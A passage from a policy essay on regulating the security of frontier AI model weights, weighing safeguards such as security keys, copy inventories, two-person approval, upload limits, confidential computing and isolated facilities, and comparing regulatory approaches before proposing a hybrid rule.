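| Isolated facilities | Plausible, with little public evidence | Possible, but needs specialists | Buildings last longer than designs | Very high |

### Logins, inventories and two-person approval

Phishing-resistant logins are the easiest safeguard to require. The technology is mature, and the evidence for it, from Google and Cloudflare, is better than for any other safeguard on the list. Anthropic was already requiring physical security keys for access to weights in May 2025. A rule should also cover the replacement of lost keys and, as the OPM breach showed, accounts that could lead an intruder to the weights indirectly.

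An inventory records where each copy of the weights is, who can read it and when it was deleted. Developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training in case a machine fails. A run that saved them every hour for 60 days would produce 1,440 copies, so software has to keep the inventory. It can compute a short fingerprint of each weight file and search the company's storage for matches. Compressing a file changes its fingerprint, so the software must also look for unexplained files of a suspicious size.

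Nobody seems to have measured how many thefts an inventory of model copies prevents. The argument for requiring one is that the other safeguards protect only the copies a developer knows about. The two known leaks, from Meta and Mistral, began with copies held by outsiders, so the inventory should include copies at customers and cloud companies. An inspector can test it by hiding a marked file in the company's storage and timing how long the inventory software takes to find it.

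Two-person approval means nobody can copy weights out of the secured system on their own. At Anthropic, an employee who needed access had to log in with a security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a stronger version for SL5 that splits the secret needed to unlock the weights between two people.

Suppose 20 people can export weights, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or hacked, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that an attacker controls enough people to export the weights is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5% per year. If an export needs two of them, the chance falls to about 0.45%. But this assumes that honest approvers read the requests and reject the bad ones. If they approve half of the bad ones, the chance of a successful export rises to about 5%. An inspector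 can measure how often approvers do this by submitting requests with poor reasons.

Requiring approval to export model weights protects only the official export route. An attacker who takes over the approval software, or an administrator who can read the storage directly, can copy the weights without approval. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover insiders like that administrator.

### How much time a data limit buys

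A data limit is a cap on how fast information can leave the machines that hold the weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed it as a defence that doesn't depend on keeping the attacker out. If all traffic passes through one device with a fixed maximum speed, even an attacker who controls every computer behind it can't send data out faster. A regulator can understand and test one simple device far more easily than all the software behind it.

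The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The last column below applies RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of the weights is ten times smaller than the file:

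| Limit per second | Data that can leave in a day | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 10.8 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 1.1 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits | 108 gigabytes | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | 9.3 days |

The bandwidth limit only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the developer notices. CISA's testers went undetected at one agency for about five months. In 150 days at 10 megabits per second, they could have taken 16 terabytes.

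The developer also can't set the limit below the traffic it needs. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI sends its customers about a terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model's weights are about the same size. A connection that can carry the text can therefore carry the weights in about a day. Readers of the post thought each figure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 terabytes, which would put the time between about two hours and ten days. The theft would take longer if the thief used only the spare capacity, to avoid cutting off customers and being noticed.

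Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the text before it leaves, so that the limit can be lower. A language model predicts each next word, and an identical model at the other end makes the same predictions, so the sender transmits only the corrections. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced text to 18% of its original size, and to 9% with models tuned to particular subjects. They estimate that this raises the time needed to steal the weights from one day to five, or to ten with the tuned models. A more radical method, in which a small model outside sends yes-or-no questions to the large one, could raise the time to 250 days, but it fails too often to use.

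Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's systems are in use but immature. Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and said it expected to tighten them until it was very difficult to steal model weights before being detected. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at Security Level 5 (SL5), but they haven't decided what the maximum speed should be.

A regulator shouldn't write a fixed speed into a rule either. It could require that copying the smallest useful version of the weights take at least three times as long as the developer took to notice the slowest theft in its latest test. If testers went unnoticed for ten days and the useful version is 100 gigabytes, copying it would have to take 30 days, which limits outgoing data to about 0.3 megabits per second, or 3.3 gigabytes a day. A research cluster that sends out only text and measurements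 could probably work within that limit, but a data centre serving millions of customers could not. Its developer would have to detect thefts faster, compress its traffic, or ask the regulator to accept a different safeguard for that site.

A data limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk or using an unlisted connection. It also doesn't prevent tampering or stop customers from training their own models on the model's answers. It barely slows the theft of anything small. At 10 megabits per second, a 100-megabyte add-on that adapts a model to a special task can be copied out in 80 seconds, and a password or a page describing a training method almost at once. Checking the model's answers for hidden data doesn't fully prevent such theft, because the slowest leaks can escape detection, as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports.

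### Encryption during use, vetting and isolation

Confidential computing, which RAND lists for SL4, decrypts the weights only inside a part of the processor that the machine's administrators and other software can't read. The chip signs a report of its identity and the software it has loaded, and the system holding the decryption keys releases them only if the report is correct.

Developers can buy chips that do some of this, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may reach the weights. Manufacturers also don't claim that their chips stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data.

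With confidential computing, an inspector can verify the chip's signed report remotely, but the report doesn't show whether the design has a flaw. Researchers also lose some freedom because only approved software can run beside the weights. A regulator could reasonably require confidential computing on new equipment that supports it, but requiring the full SL5 version would be premature while these problems remain.

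*Staff vetting.* Thiergart and colleagues' scheme assigns every job to one of five levels based on what the person can access. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

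Private companies can't search intelligence files when they screen employees, and any screening produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom works for a foreign government, and its checks flag 80% of spies and 5% of innocent people. The checks would flag about 50 innocent people and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy. Foreign researchers would probably bear much of the burden, because their records are harder to check. State laws, including California's and Illinois's, may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

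A regulator can therefore require developers to run basic background checks, and repeat them periodically, on people who can export model weights, but it shouldn't rely on the results. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's own vetting programmes, which might help more than a stricter rule.

An isolated facility has no connection to the outside world. The SL5 draft also calls for shielded walls that block radio signals, a ban on wireless devices, and double doors that let people in one at a time. Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. All software must be tested and signed before it runs near the weights, so nobody may write and run code interactively there. This restriction would change how researchers work more than any other safeguard here, because they often try an idea, look at the result and change the code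 minutes later. The draft lets them experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network.

The technology is still at the prototype stage for AI. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers. It is too early to require every developer to build such a facility. But buildings and chips take years to plan, so a regulator could require developers of the most capable models to submit a design and a schedule now.

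### Principles, binding rules or private overseers

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would closely watch how companies apply the principles, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that companies are best placed to invent safeguards, and that regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules. The paper accepts that more rules may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

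They treat security as a partial exception and place it in the middle of the range between principles and rules, because national security experts already know a great deal about state attackers and can help regulators write requirements. The assumptions also fit some safeguards better than others. Phishing is well understood and the remedy has existed for years, so regulators gain little by waiting. Their case for starting with principles is much stronger for confidential computing.

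Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants binding federal standards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. Its detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have the regulator revise the standards on a fixed cycle without ever letting the level of safety fall. Government examiners would separately check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Approved private firms could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge the quality of the frameworks itself.

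This would fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let developers choose what to promise. But the plan's five required risk areas don't include theft of model weights, so Congress would have to add it. A minimum that can never be lowered may also preserve bad rules, such as the old requirement to change passwords regularly. ARI partly addresses this problem by allowing a technical requirement to be relaxed if the public remains as safe as before.

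Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards, and the government would supervise them to prevent them from competing by lowering their standards.

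Private bodies might hire experts and update their standards faster. But a developer that can choose its overseer can choose a lenient one, and the pollution audits in Gujarat show how much that can distort results. The reward, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, also doesn't fit weight security very well. Because thieves aren't customers, it gives a developer no direct reason to prevent theft unless the overseer also requires it. A June 2026 House draft includes part of this idea. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes independent verification organisations alongside voluntary federal security standards.

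Others object to fixing any technical detail in law. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument about how a law should determine which companies it covers. Many proposals cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies based on their yearly spending on AI research. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, since a rule that names a product or a speed can become outdated just as quickly. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) also warn in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that technical progress is outpacing the regulatory cycle.

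This objection works well against badly worded controls but less well against controls in general. For example, the rule "Nobody may export the weights alone" doesn't depend on any particular technology and could have been written 20 years ago.

### A hybrid rule

A rule for developers whose models would be dangerous in the wrong hands could combine these ideas in four parts:

1. *A short mandatory baseline.* The developer must use phishing-resistant logins, keep an inventory of weight copies, require two people to approve an export, and limit outbound data according to how fast it detects thefts. No manager at the company may waive any of these.
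2. *An attacker-based outcome.* Testers with the resources of a criminal gang (RAND's OC3) must fail to reach a decoy file stored beside the weights. For the most dangerous models, the regulator also reviews the developer's plan against state attackers, and government testers start from inside the network.
3. *Compensating controls.* The developer may replace a baseline safeguard if the regulator agrees in advance and testers have attacked the replacement.
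4. *Scheduled revision.* Every two years the regulator must renew, change or drop each baseline safeguard and publish its reasons. The required outcome stays in force meanwhile.

Suppose a developer wants to train one model across three data centres, which must exchange far more data than the limit allows. Under a purely prescriptive rule, it would have to abandon the plan or break the law. Here it could propose treating the three sites as one secured system, with encrypted links between them and the usual limit on everything that leaves the group. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Testers would attack the links before the regulator decided on the proposal.

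The fourth part would put individual safeguards up for review instead of setting an end date for the whole law. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the chemical-security programme ended that way because one senator objected. Reviewing safeguards individually means a bad one can be removed while the others stay in force.

### Objections to the hybrid

A company may treat the baseline as all it needs to do. The outcome test is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the testers are good and failure has consequences. If the regulator can't hire good testers, the hybrid becomes just a list of four safeguards. Those safeguards are useful, but having them doesn't show that a developer could keep out a gang.

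The second part also requires a more skilled regulator, because judging a substitute safeguard takes more expertise than checking a list. TSA had too few pipeline specialists to assess operators' alternatives. Developers could also submit dozens of proposals and put off complying while they wait for decisions. The regulator could require the original safeguard until it decides, but this would penalise developers with good ideas whenever the regulator was slow.

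Common rules could also give companies the same weaknesses. If every developer buys the same security key or data-limiting device, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. Requirements that name a property instead of a product reduce this risk, although companies may still choose the same supplier.

The four baseline safeguards would take little of most researchers' time, except for the data limit at busy sites. Preparing for state attackers would take much more. If foreign competitors don't face similar rules, American developers could lose some of the lead that the security is partly meant to protect. But that lead is worth less if a competitor can copy the finished model.

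Congress may not pass the harder parts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests the baseline has a fair chance, since at least one leading developer reported in 2025 that it used security keys, two-person approval and early data limits. Government testers and approval of plans have no such precedent at AI developers.

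The most serious objection is that the baseline may not stop a determined state. An intelligence service could use a software flaw nobody else knows about, corrupt a supplier, or recruit both people needed to approve an export. The data limit would still slow the theft only if the attacker had no other way to remove the files. No public test shows how long these four safeguards would withstand such an attacker, so testing under the second part of the rule would have to determine this.
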